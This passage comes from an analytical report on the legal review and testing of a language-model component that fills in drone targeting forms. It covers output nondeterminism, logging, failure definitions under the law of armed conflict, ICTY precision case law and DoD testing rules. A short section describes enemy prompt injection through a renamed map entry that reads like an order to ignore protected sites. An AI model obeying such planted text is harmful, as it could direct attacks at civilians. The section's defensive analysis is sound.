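Thinking Machines Lab found that multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result every time. It therefore rejects, for ordinary text generation, the popular explanation that outputs vary because the GPU's processing units finish in an unpredictable order. An army can remove the main cause of the variation by giving the tasking component its own server and processing one order at a time, but engineers still have to check for other causes. Qi and colleagues found that on one type of GPU, the Nvidia H100, the same prompt could produce different outputs even when it was alone in the batch. The variation disappeared when they disabled one standard routine.

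Different types of GPU also use different routines and internal arithmetic. Cooper and colleagues ran seven matrix calculations on three types of GPU, using an existing method meant to make results more reproducible. None of the seven gave identical results on all three. Their own method gave identical results, but it covers only part of the model's computation.

### How much the outputs vary

Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, so this first difference was harmless.

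Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, varied the hardware as well. They ran four models at temperature zero in 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. On a small set of competition mathematics problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups. The two models that did not write out long reasoning varied by less than 2 points. Storing and computing numbers with 32 bits instead of the usual 16 removed nearly all the variation. The results suggest that a component will be harder to reproduce if it reasons at length before filling in the form than if it fills it in directly.

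Changes in the substance of an answer matter more to a reviewer than changes in its wording. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load and changed nothing else. The text changed on 790 problems for one model and 484 for the other, but the final answer changed on only 33 and 16. Overall accuracy stayed within about 0.3 percentage points for each model. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) similarly reports that, at temperature zero, the wording differed in about 1 to 7 per cent of cases, but another language model judged the meaning to be the same in more than 99 per cent.

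These figures are reassuring about averages but less so about a single strike. The experiment closest to the tasking component is by Qi and colleagues, who used 188 queries that require a model to turn a request into a function call, a structured command to other software. Two of the 188 produced a different call when only the shape of the batch changed. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate reliably, and the change may not have mattered in either, but they show that the effect can occur in short, structured outputs.

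Models are much less consistent on difficult tasks with long answers. National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025) describes a study that gave legal tasks to four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, 1,000 times each, under settings chosen to maximise consistency. The models were 97 to 100 per cent consistent on multiple-choice questions, but on complex tasks the best model reached the same outcome by the same reasoning only 57 per cent of the time. Choosing a target type from a fixed list is more like answering a multiple-choice question, though an ambiguous order requires some interpretation first. The models are now old, so the gap between the two kinds of task is more informative than the percentages.

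### What deterministic serving costs

Thinking Machines Lab fixed the problem by writing GPU routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With these batch-invariant routines, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first version of the new routines and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for running language models on servers, adopted the routines within weeks. Its competitor vLLM has a similar mode.

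Later measurements of the slowdown differ widely. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode processed 24 to 36 per cent less text when working through a large stock of requests. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, batch-invariant routines more than doubled the waiting time and cut output by up to 74 per cent. Xin and colleagues measured 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per token for the two programs' deterministic modes, with the worst slowdowns on servers that could not keep up with their queue. Their own method took only 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time on the same models. *EigenAI* (2026) reports a delay of about 1.8 per cent for its developers' own system.

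The slowdown is a weak reason not to make the tasking component deterministic. The form is short, and a commander would hardly notice if it took two seconds instead of one. The slowdown could matter on a server shared by a whole headquarters, because in SGLang's deterministic mode one deterministic request slows down every other request in its batch. When one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a deterministic answer, output fell by 56 per cent. Gond and colleagues avoid most of this loss by generating text at full speed, rechecking only the requests that need deterministic answers with a fixed calculation, and redoing any tokens that differ. Output then fell by about 2 per cent.

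However, a reviewer should not assume that a mode labelled "deterministic" gives reproducible results. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang on two models. On Llama 3.1, both modes gave identical scores in every comparison that used one particular routine for attention, a central step in the model's computation. On Gemma 3, both modes produced mismatches in every category of test, whichever routine they used. Mismatched scores do not always change the text, but they break the guarantee of determinism. vLLM's own documentation, *Batch Invariance*, describes the feature as under active development and lists gaps in its support for several GPUs. Engineers therefore have to test determinism for the exact combination of model, software and hardware that the army will use.

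### Which kind of reproducibility each task needs

Exact reproducibility means that the same input gives the same output every time. Statistical reproducibility means that repeated tests give the same failure rate within a stated margin, even though individual outputs differ. Reconstruction means finding out what happened in a particular event. Discussions of "reproducible AI" often fail to distinguish these, so an army could pay for one when it needs another.

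A legal review needs statistical reproducibility, because the reviewer wants to know how often the component will fail in normal use. Xin and colleagues' results show that this rate can be stable while individual answers change. Exact reproducibility isn't enough for a review, because a component that reports every rocket launcher as a vehicle is also exactly reproducible. Qin and colleagues make the same point about their own formal definition, which requires identical outputs but not correct ones.

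The margin has to cover the set-ups that forces will use. Yuan and colleagues advise researchers either to sample many times at a temperature above zero and report error bars, or to run once at temperature zero with 32-bit numbers. The second option would mislead a reviewer if the component in the field used 16-bit numbers, because the test would have measured a different set-up.

An operational test, in which ordinary users try the component under realistic conditions, also needs statistical reproducibility, with the load on the server varying as it would in an operation. If a deterministic mode were switched on for the test and off in the field, the test would not examine the component as it is actually used. Exact reproducibility is still very useful to engineers who have to explain a failure, because they can rerun the order that failed and change one thing at a time.

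Gond and colleagues go further and list evaluation runs, safety audits and regression tests among the tasks that require exact reproducibility. That requirement seems too strict for regression tests, which repeat earlier tests after a change to see whether anything has got worse. If the army has replaced the model, many outputs will differ, and the reviewer needs to know whether failures have become more frequent. An exact comparison helps when a change, such as a move to an identical server, was supposed to have no effect.

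To reconstruct an attack, investigators need a log most of all. If drones have attacked a family car, investigators must know what the operator ordered, what the model produced and what the operator confirmed. Rerunning the order cannot replace this record, because a model that fills in "rocket launcher" on the rerun may have filled in "vehicle" on the day of the attack.

Once the log exists, exact reproducibility lets investigators rerun the order with a corrected map and see whether the target type changes. Without exact reproducibility, they would have to run both versions many times and compare how often each target type appears, which shows what was likely but not what would have happened. A rerun can also reveal that the component was not running the approved configuration. *DiFR* covers the harder case of checking that an output came from the stated model when exact reruns are impossible.

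Variation in the model may be tolerable if it cannot affect the final result. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that not every model run has to be deterministic, as long as variation does not reach the states a process treats as authoritative. For the tasking component, that state is the confirmed task. Since the checking program accepts "vehicle", only the operator can keep that error out of the confirmed task.

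### Should the army fix the seed or set the temperature to zero?

When the temperature is above zero, the software makes random draws using a generator that starts from a number called the seed. With the same seed and deterministic serving, the outputs repeat exactly. At temperature zero, the software makes no random draws, so no seed is needed.

The usual argument for either measure is that it makes replay possible, but it also makes testing more efficient. If a given order always produces the same form, testers need to run it only once and can use the remaining runs to test other wordings. Temperature zero also suits the tasking component because variety is undesirable in a targeting form.

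The drawback is that errors recur. Suppose 100 units send the same standard order with the same context, and the model gives the wrong target type a probability of 2 per cent. With a new seed each time, about two of the 100 forms will be wrong. With one fixed seed, either all 100 will be right or all 100 will be wrong, although the average number of errors is the same. Temperature zero would remove this particular error, but where the wrong token is the most likely one, as in the earlier example of "Take out the launcher by the bridge", it would produce the error every time. Such wordings may be rare among all orders.

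A recurring error is easier to find and fix than an intermittent one, so this drawback is smaller than it looks, provided someone tests the wording before an operator uses it. Neither measure reduces prompt sensitivity, because a reworded order is a new input.

Making results reproducible can also remove a useful warning. The National Law Review article recommends running a query several times and treating disagreement between the answers as a warning. At temperature zero with deterministic serving, the answers always agree, even when two target types were almost equally probable. The software can restore the warning by recording the probabilities of the competing target types. A result that won by 50 per cent to 45 deserves a second look, even if it would win every time.

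Randomly sampled answers can still be replayed. Xin and colleagues generated 512 answers at temperature 1 with recorded seeds, and all 512 repeated exactly in different batches. An army could therefore draw a new seed for each order and log it. But for this component, temperature zero with deterministic serving seems the better choice, as long as the software also records the probabilities. An army that uses a commercial service may not be able to set the temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 did not let users do so.

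### The records to demand

Zhao and colleagues state precisely what their guarantee depends on: the weights, the sampling settings, the hardware, the software and the way the model is divided among GPUs. They make no promise if the type of GPU, the version of the routines or the number format changes. A reviewer can ask for the same precision. The configuration record for the tasking component should contain:

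- a cryptographic hash of the weights, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and the number format;
- the full text of the standing instructions and template, including anything that software inserts automatically, such as the date;
- the temperature, the rule for choosing seeds, any limit on output length and the permitted values for each field;
- the versions of the map and the list of protected sites, with the times of their last updates;
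- the versions of the transcription software, the map search and the checking program;
- the version and settings of the serving software, including the attention routine and any deterministic mode;
- the type and number of GPUs and the division of the model among them.

A supplier that hosts the model on its own servers may refuse to disclose some of this. The reviewer can still approve the component based on repeated tests, but the approval depends on the supplier's promise that nothing has changed, and the file should record this dependence.

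The event log covers each order separately. The Senate committee's draft for fiscal year 2027 would require records of the data and logic behind target selection, but "logic" is a vague word for a language model. A written explanation that the model generates afterwards is just more output and may not describe how it arrived at the target type. The log should instead preserve what went in, what came out and what people did with it:

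- the operator's order as typed, or the sound recording and its transcript;
- the complete context that the model received, including the map entries and drone positions at that moment;
- a reference to the configuration record, and the seed if there was one;
- the form exactly as the model generated it, with the probabilities of the competing target types;
- the result of the automatic check;
- what the operator's screen showed, any corrections, and the times of display and confirmation;
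- the task as the drones received it.

The gap between display and confirmation shows whether the operator had time to read the form. The drones need their own log of what they detected and attacked, since the language model plays no part after the confirmation. Most of the component's log is text, so storage should not be a problem. Secrecy is a bigger problem, because the entries contain the positions of friendly forces. The army should encrypt the entries and keep copies where neither the unit nor the supplier can edit them.

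Before approving the component, the reviewer should pick a few logged test orders, including some that went wrong, and ask engineers who did not run the tests to reproduce the results from the records alone. If the component is supposed to be deterministic and they get a different form, either the serving software does not work as promised or something that affects the output is missing from the record.

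## Defining a failure in legal terms and how often it may happen

Repeated tests of the tasking component produce a large number of forms, many of which differ from what the tester expected. To compute a failure rate, the tester has to know which differences count as failures. An engineer cannot tell from a form whether it violates the principle of distinction, so a lawyer has to work out beforehand what a form that violates it would contain.

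### Turning the rules into things to count

A legally relevant failure is an output that could lead to an unlawful attack if forces acted on it in normal use. The tester scores each output as the model generated it, even if an attentive operator would have corrected it. Otherwise the failure rate would reflect the operator's performance as well as the model's.

The rule of distinction requires forces to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The language model violates this rule when it names the wrong target, for example by substituting "vehicle" for "rocket launcher". It can also change "observe and report" to "attack", which makes a target of something the operator only wanted to observe.

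An invented coordinate is the typical failure relevant to the ban on indiscriminate attacks. If the map search finds no bridge with the name the operator typed, the model may fill in a plausible grid reference, and the drones will search a place that nobody chose. A search area several times larger than the operator asked for has a similar effect.

For proportionality, the relevant failure is a dropped restriction. A commander may judge that an attack near a market is acceptable only after 22:00, when the market closes. If the form leaves out the time, the drones may attack at noon, and nobody has judged that attack to be proportionate.

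The duty to take precautions includes cancelling or suspending an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. An operator may write "Call it off, there are families on the bridge", and the model may fail to change the task from attack to observation, or may change the wrong task. The operator's confirmation offers some protection against a faulty new attack, but less against a faulty cancellation, because drones that already have a task carry on with it while the operator rejects the model's output and tries again. This is a good reason to have a stop button that does not depend on the model.

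Many other differences are harmless. The table below sorts some possible results of the order "Destroy the rocket launcher at the north end of the bridge after 22:00, when the market closes. Keep away from the clinic." Local time is two hours ahead of UTC, and the drones treat a time without a time zone label as local.

| What the form contains | Legally relevant failure? |
|---|---|
| The right coordinates in a different format | No |
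| Start time "20:00 UTC" | No, this is 22:00 local time |
| Start time "20:00" | Yes, the market is still open |
| Target type "vehicle" | Yes |
| No mention of the clinic | Yes |
| An instruction to observe and not attack | No, but the component has failed the operator |

The two start times differ only in a time-zone label, but the wrong one would send drones to a crowded market. Measuring the similarity of the text would therefore be of little use. The tester has to compare what the drones would do under each form.

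The last row matters because a component that turned every order into observation would have no legally relevant failures and no military value. The Department of Defense directive addresses this in its definition of failure, where minimizing failure means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The tester should report the two kinds of failure separately, so that good performance on one can't hide bad performance on the other.

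The directive defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, including unacceptable collateral damage. This category does not quite fit a legal reviewer's needs. If the model sends the drones to an enemy ammunition truck instead of the launcher, the engagement is unintended but probably lawful. But if an operator orders a strike on a building because a model's summary left out that it is now a school, the operator did intend to hit that building. It is debatable whether the directive's definition covers that strike, but a legal review should try to prevent it.

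A mistaken strike is not automatically unlawful. The usual standard for a human attacker is whether they reasonably believed the target was military, so a commander with good reason to trust the form may have broken no rule. But the reviewer is judging the component, not the commander. A more useful test is whether an operator who knew all the facts could lawfully have ordered exactly what the form contains. An attack on the ammunition truck would pass, but nobody could lawfully order an attack on every vehicle near a busy bridge, so that form is a failure.

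The tester needs facts as well as orders to apply this test. For each test order, a lawyer and an officer should write a short scenario that gives the positions of civilians and protected sites. They should also list the acceptable forms before anyone runs the model, because if they decide afterwards, they will be tempted to find reasons to accept a strange form.

### Judgments that stay with the commander

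Testing can establish whether the component passed on the 22:00 restriction, but not whether that restriction was right. The commander has to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage of destroying this launcher tonight, and both may change within an hour. The commander also has to judge whether the information about the target is good enough, whether there is time to wait for better information, and whether to warn civilians first.

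Even judges with years to study an attack find proportionality hard to assess. In the Gotovina case, discussed below, the trial judges found that Croatian forces had acted disproportionately when they shelled places where a Serb leader, Milan Martić, might have been. On appeal, the ICTY (2012), the United Nations tribunal for crimes in the former Yugoslavia, gave this finding little weight because the trial judges had not concretely assessed the military advantage or made findings on the resulting damage or casualties. A tester who tried to mark forms as "proportionate" or "disproportionate" would have even less information.

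However, a tester can check whether the model has made one of these judgments without flagging it. If the order does not give the number of drones and the model enters four, the model has made a choice that affects the expected harm. The component should leave the field empty or ask for the number. The tester can count how often it fills a field when neither the order nor the standing instructions supply a value, without deciding whether four was a sensible number.

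### How much inaccuracy courts have accepted

The general rules on attacks contain no figure for permissible error. The ICTY's case law on artillery is the nearest thing to guidance, and Maya Brehm compares the cases in a chapter of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *Weapons and the International Rule of Law* (2017).

In May 1995, Martić ordered rocket attacks on Zagreb. His forces fired the M-87 Orkan, an unguided rocket, from 47 to 51 kilometres away, about the limit of its range. In its trial judgment, the ICTY (2007) found that at this distance a rocket could stray by about 1,000 metres in any direction. Each rocket scattered 288 bomblets over about two hectares. The judges concluded that the Orkan, because of its characteristics and the firing range in this instance, was "incapable of hitting specific targets", and that it made no difference whether there were military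 targets in Zagreb.

Martić's lawyers argued on appeal that the typical error was much smaller, within an ellipse of 180 by 165 metres. The ICTY (2008) replied that nobody had explained how this figure was calculated and that, even if it were right, the trial judges' conclusion would hardly be unreasonable. It upheld the finding "in the circumstances of the case".

The case shows that inaccuracy alone can make an attack unlawful, and that judges can infer an attack on civilians from the use of an indiscriminate weapon. It does not set a legal limit on aiming error at either 1,000 or 180 metres. The appeal judges decided only whether the earlier conclusion was reasonable, and the weapon also spread bomblets, so the aiming error was only part of the problem. Brehm finds it unclear how the measurements led to the legal result. Experts had considered the Orkan suitable for targets of at least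 300 by 200 metres, and Zagreb's defence ministry complex exceeded that minimum, at 300 by 400 metres.

The Galić case concerned the siege of Sarajevo, including a mortar shell that killed more than 60 people in the Markale market in February 1994. According to Brehm, the appeal judges relied on testimony that an experienced crew could land its first shot within 200 or 300 metres of its target. The nearest military target was 300 metres from the market, so the crew had aimed at a civilian area. The defence objected that mortars are imprecise, but the prosecution successfully replied that the defence had to explain how inaccuracy could be acceptable when the attacker knew about it beforehand.

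This exchange is the case law most directly relevant to language models. Once tests have shown that the tasking component enters the wrong target type in one order out of 1,000, the army cannot treat the next such error as an unforeseeable accident, because the reviewer's report proves that the army knew such errors occur.

The trial judges in Gotovina tried to set a numerical threshold for identifying indiscriminate shelling. Croatian forces under General Ante Gotovina had shelled Knin and three other towns in August 1995. The judges assumed that shells landing within 200 metres of a military target had been fired at it, and treated every shell that landed further away as a sign of an indiscriminate attack.

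No witness proposed 200 metres. An artillery expert estimated that a different gun firing over 14.5 kilometres could have errors of up to 55 metres in range from internal causes, and another 18 to 60 metres from each of several outside factors, such as wind. The Croatian chief of artillery estimated the error in distance at 70 to 75 metres for a gun 26 kilometres away. A UN officer considered it acceptable for the first shot to land within 400 metres of the target.

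The ICTY appeal judges held that the trial judges should have based their margin of error on evidence and explained it. They also objected to using one margin for all four towns when the firing distances differed by as much as eight kilometres. Three of the five judges concluded that, without an established margin, they could not rule out that every shell had been aimed at a legitimate target. They reversed the finding of unlawful attacks and acquitted Gotovina.

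The appeal judges rejected a number that had no source, but they did not rule out numerical standards in the law of targeting. In a footnote, they declined to take a position on whether weapons with particular ranges of error would be lawful. Fausto Pocar, one of the two dissenters, asked whether the majority thought the right standard was 400 metres, 100 or zero, and Brehm observed in 2017 that nobody had answered him. A reviewer who writes that "99.9 per cent accuracy is acceptable" also makes the mistake of using a number without a source, unless the figure is derived from evidence about the component under review in the conditions in which forces will use it.

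In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so the missing evidence about the guns helped Gotovina. In a weapons review, missing evidence about how often a component fails should count against the weapon. If nobody knows the failure rate, the state has not done what Article 36 requires.

### Percentages in treaties and policies

States have sometimes agreed on maximum failure rates for weapons. The United Nations' *Amended Protocol II*, a 1996 treaty on mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, covers anti-personnel mines scattered by artillery or aircraft. Manufacturers must design and build these mines so that no more than 10 per cent fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a back-up that deactivates it, for instance when its battery runs out. With both mechanisms, no more than one mine in 1,000 may still work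 after 120 days.

The second figure is so much lower because a mine stays dangerous only if both mechanisms fail. If they fail independently and 10 per cent of mines do not destroy themselves, the back-up may fail in about one case out of 100:

$$0.10 \times 0.01 = 0.001$$

The operator also acts as a kind of back-up for the tasking component, but the two are less independent than the parts of a mine. If the model generates a form that is wrong but plausible, an operator in a hurry may not notice the error.

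The mine rules show that states can agree on a tolerable failure rate for a device that may kill civilians. But the percentages only limit how many mines may remain dangerous for too long. They don't allow forces to aim even one mine in 1,000 at civilians, and other rules still govern where forces may lay mines. Parties to the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines may not use them at all, so the percentages no longer matter for those states.

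American policy on cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets, has used a similar figure. A 2001 policy of Defense Secretary William Cohen required bomblets produced from 2005 on to fail less than 1 per cent of the time, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States*. In 2008 a later secretary, Robert Gates, decided that from 2018 forces would use only types with failure rates below 1 per cent, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Policy for Cluster Bombs* reported. A 2017 policy postponed that restriction indefinitely before it took effect, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Central Command Contradicts Cluster Munition Policy* (2026), which also mentions reports of a new purchase worth at least $210 million. *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on Cluster Munitions Purchase*, by Jacobs and Houlahan, two members of Congress who oppose that purchase, puts the failure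 rates of cluster munitions at 2 to 40 per cent.

A defence department can set itself a numerical limit and drop it when it becomes inconvenient. As with the mines, the limit covers bomblets that fail to explode, so it is not evidence that the law accepts a 1 per cent rate of attacks on the wrong target. Even a rate that sounds low can leave a lot of danger. At a 1 per cent failure rate, each Orkan rocket would leave about three unexploded bomblets on the ground.

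### How a text error differs from a stray shell

A language model's errors could be treated like the scatter of artillery shells. Nobody can predict where a particular shell will land, only how a large number of them will spread. Similarly, nobody can predict whether the model will make an error on a particular form, only how often it will do so over a large number of them. Artillery officers describe the spread of shells by the circular error probable, the radius of a circle around the aiming point that contains half of the impacts. Brehm cites a US field manual that classes weapons as "area capabilities" if this radius exceeds 50 metres. A failure rate could serve the same purpose for the tasking component.

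But a shell that misses usually lands near its target. Even the Orkan strayed by about a kilometre, so a commander could in principle have kept it well away from a city. A text error has no such natural limit. If the form gives a latitude in decimal degrees, one wrong digit in the third decimal place moves the search area by between about 100 metres and a kilometre, and one in the first decimal place moves it by at least 11 kilometres. An error such as "vehicle" for "rocket launcher" can't be measured as a distance. Software that rejects any area outside a boundary the commander has drawn would make coordinate errors much more like shell misses.

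The scatter of shells is also easier to predict in untested conditions than a language model's errors. Engineers who have measured a gun's scatter at several distances can estimate it for the distances in between, because the same physics applies. Wordings of an input have no comparable scale, so engineers cannot calculate the result for one wording from correct results for two others.

Brehm explains that artillery gunners distinguish precision error, which varies from round to round, from error that affects all rounds on one occasion in the same way, for example because of the weather. A language model has both kinds of error. Random sampling makes individual forms differ, while a flaw in the weights or standing instructions affects every unit that uses the same configuration.

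Gunners can correct a shared error by watching where the first shells land. In Gotovina, a defence expert pointed out that nobody had observed the fire on Knin and adjusted it, so all 900 rounds were in effect first rounds. Units that use the same language model are in much the same position if none of them hears about the others' errors.

### Failures over thousands of orders

A rate of one legally relevant failure per 1,000 orders sounds low. Over a campaign of 5,000 orders, however, it means five expected failures. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is

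$$1 - 0.999^{5000} \approx 0.993$$

or about 99 per cent. Other rates give the following results over the same 5,000 orders:

| Failure rate | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05 | 5% |

Not all of these faulty forms would lead to unlawful strikes, because operators will catch some of them and some drones will find nothing that matches the wrong target type. If operators caught nine failures out of ten, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would send as many faulty tasks to the drones as a rate of 1 in 10,000 with no operator checks. There would still be a 39 per cent chance that at least one faulty task reached the drones.

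Real failures will not be independent. Suppose that the 5,000 orders consist of 1,000 standard orders, which units send five times each in the same context. Because the component is deterministic, a standard order fails either every time or never, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing every time. The expected number of failures is still five, but both extremes become more likely. The chance of no failures during the campaign rises from less than 1 per cent to 37 per cent, and the chance of 15 or more rises from about 0.02 per cent to 8 per cent.

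An average failure rate therefore doesn't describe the risk fully. The reviewer should also ask how many failures one flaw could cause before anyone notices it. With five repetitions the answer is five, but if every drone unit in an army sends the same order on the first morning of an offensive, it could be several hundred. (An average can also hide a much higher rate for one group of people than for another.)

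The law makes it important to notice failures early. In Martić, the ICTY trial judges observed that media coverage of the first day's attack on Zagreb had left no doubt about the Orkan's effects, and Martić's forces fired it again the next day. An army that learns from one wrong strike that the component misreads a certain order, and lets other units keep using the component, would struggle to call the later strikes mistakes. If the component is deterministic, the army should expect the same order to produce the same result.

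The failure rate also depends on which orders the tester counts, so it is useful only if the tester states which ones were included. Of the campaign's 5,000 orders, 500 might authorise an attack and the rest only observation. A tester who used only the 500 attack orders would miss cases in which the model turns an observation order into an attack. If this happened in one observation order out of 1,000, it would add four or five unauthorised attacks to the campaign.

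### Rival standards for an acceptable rate

The US directive sets no acceptable level of risk or reliability. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing research priorities, which include "the establishment of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. It is unclear whether the department has published any such thresholds elsewhere. Keeping them secret would not be unusual. Brehm notes that the levels of collateral damage that armed forces accept in particular situations are not public.

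There is no official figure, but one popular proposal is that a machine should do at least as well as a competent human. Some specialists in weapons review regard this as a minimum and want machines to exceed it where possible. An advantage of the proposal is that testers can apply it by giving the same orders to trained staff officers, having them fill in the form by hand, and counting the failures in the same way. It would also be odd to reject a component that makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces.

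Comparing the model's error rate with that of human officers ignores volume and correlation. If officers make a legally relevant error in one form out of 500 and the model in one out of 1,000, but the model's speed leads the army to send four times as many orders, the number of failures doubles even though the error rate is halved. Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes, whereas officers make different ones from one another. The legal standard for humans is reasonable belief, which concerns what a person had grounds to think and was never a permitted rate of error.

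A fixed numerical limit, such as one failure in 10,000 orders, is easier to check and harder to dispute. The mine protocol is a loose precedent. But a single limit counts all failures equally, whatever harm they do. A form that leaves out a clinic at the edge of the search area may do no harm, while one that swaps two villages could kill dozens of people. Someone also has to be able to explain where the number came from, which was the problem in Gotovina.

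Setting the limit according to the consequences of a failure addresses both points. The Department of Defense directive takes this approach for weapons that need senior review, requiring test plans to aim for "a sufficient standard consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement". Under such a standard, a component that tasks drones carrying small warheads could pass with a higher failure rate in open desert than in a city. But "sufficient" is so vague that an official who wants the weapon soon could accept almost any standard.

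The ICRC, by contrast, recommended in its 2021 position on autonomous weapons that states prohibit those whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain. This is a proposal for new law, though the ICRC bases it partly on the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks. Because it covers only autonomous weapons, it would apply to the tasking component only where the operator has not really selected the target.

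On a strict reading, the ICRC's approach would exclude language models from such weapons, since developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. That seems too strict, because nobody can predict the path of a particular shell either, and few people regard all artillery as unlawful. Artillery is acceptable in the right place because its users know how the shells spread and how far they can stray. Similarly, it seems fair to require that a language model component have a failure rate that stays stable across the wordings and conditions of normal use, and some limit on the harm that a single failure can do. A component that cannot meet these conditions should not pass review, however few failures it had in testing, because there is no reason to expect its failure rate to stay the same in the field.

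For a component that does meet them, the limit scaled to consequences is the best of the remaining standards, provided that someone converts it into numbers before testing begins. If $N$ is the number of orders in a campaign, $c$ the share of failures that operators catch, and $H$ the largest expected number of faulty tasks that may reach the drones, the highest acceptable failure rate is

$$p = \frac{H}{N(1-c)}$$

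If a campaign has 5,000 orders, operators catch 90 per cent of failures, and the limit $H$ is 0.05 faulty tasks per campaign, the component may fail on at most one order in 10,000. $H$ could be lower for orders on targets in a crowded city than for orders on targets in the desert. The review can also require the component to do at least as well as the staff officers, so that a generous $H$ does not lead to the approval of a component that is worse than they are.

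Testers can estimate $c$ and planners can supply $N$, but no test can determine $H$, the number of potentially unlawful attacks a state is willing to risk for faster orders. Engineers should not have to choose that number by themselves. If the file gives a value for $H$ without naming a responsible official, the reviewer should send the file back.

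## What existing autonomy-testing rules demand and where a language model does not fit

A limit on failures is useful only if someone tests whether the component stays within it. The main public US rules for such tests are in Directive 3000.09. The tasking component would have to meet them even where it is exempt from senior review.

The Department of Defense directive sets out its testing requirements in three places. A policy section and a testing section cover every weapon within the directive's scope, and a third set of requirements applies only to weapons that need senior review. Officials must verify before development that adequate test plans exist, and before fielding that the tests assessed the system under realistic conditions. The tests must provide "sufficient confidence", which is less than proof, and the directive does not prescribe a method.

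### Functioning as anticipated against an adaptive enemy

A weapon must function "as anticipated" in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt and take practicable countermeasures. For the tasking component, the lists of acceptable forms define what is anticipated, so the "as anticipated" half of the clause poses no special difficulty.

Enemy interference is a bigger problem. An enemy can use jamming or decoys against a missile, but can also use text against a language model, which engineers call prompt injection. The model receives the order mixed with map entries and drone data, and it does not reliably distinguish commands from information. If the map takes place names from a public source, somebody could rename a farm so that its name reads like an instruction to ignore the list of protected sites.

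Engineers can close the obvious routes by accepting map data only from a controlled source and by using ordinary software to check each form against the protected sites. Testers can then attack the remaining routes. But withstanding 500 known attacks is little evidence that the model will withstand a new one. It is safer to rely on limits to an enemy's access to the model, and to what a manipulated model can do, than on the model's test results.

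### Staying within limits or asking the operator

The weapon must complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator.

A language model can meet this requirement only with help from ordinary software. The drones' flight software can keep them inside an area and hold them back until a given time, but it takes both limits from the form. If the model has entered 20:00 instead of 22:00, the software will enforce the wrong time. Limits that the commander sets and software enforces would work for times as well as areas, provided that the model cannot change them.

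Language models are good at phrasing questions in plain language, which suits the duty to ask the operator. They are less reliable at detecting when they need to ask. Conventional software can trigger the question, for instance whenever the map search returns two bridges or the two most likely target types have similar probabilities.

Some doubts arise only after the drones have left. Tan imagines a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may search for them one by one. At that stage, only the drones' own software can halt the attack or request clarification. The form could still help if it had a field for what to do when the target has moved. Without one, the result may depend on whether the operator happened to write "the formation" or "the tanks".

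### Unanticipated emergent behaviour

Testing must also include an analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior". The directive does not define the phrase, but the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, defines emergent behaviour as unexpected behaviour that arises from the interaction of simple components and that nobody explicitly programmed. Nobody explicitly programmed a language model to fill in forms either, so only the word "unexpected" distinguishes emergent behaviour from the model's other behaviour.

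Language models often have unexpected abilities. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of ChatGPT, whose ability to write computer programs somewhat surprised its developers. Testers may therefore have to find out which other tasks a model can do reliably, as well as how well it does the one they specified.

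Hidden capabilities matter less for the tasking component, because the model can only fill a form with permitted values. Surprises are more likely to come from how the model and its users interact. Suppose operators notice that the component sensibly guesses a missing target type from earlier messages, so they begin to leave it out of their orders. After a month, the model is choosing the target type in half of all tasks, with no change to the software. Testers using carefully written orders would miss this, but they might catch it in a trial with the same operators over several weeks.

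The clause requires an analysis of surprises but does not require that there be none, so a language model can meet it. The analysis will never be complete, but that is true of any complicated weapon.

### Transparent, auditable and explainable technology

The directive requires technologies and data sources to be transparent to relevant personnel, who must be able to audit and explain them. The audit requirement is the easiest to meet because the event log supports auditing.

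Transparency about data sources depends partly on the supplier. The army knows which map it uses, but it may not know what text a company used to train the model. The guidebook recommends model cards and data cards, short documents in which developers describe a model's intended uses, known weaknesses and training data. These help, but they include only what the developer chose to disclose.

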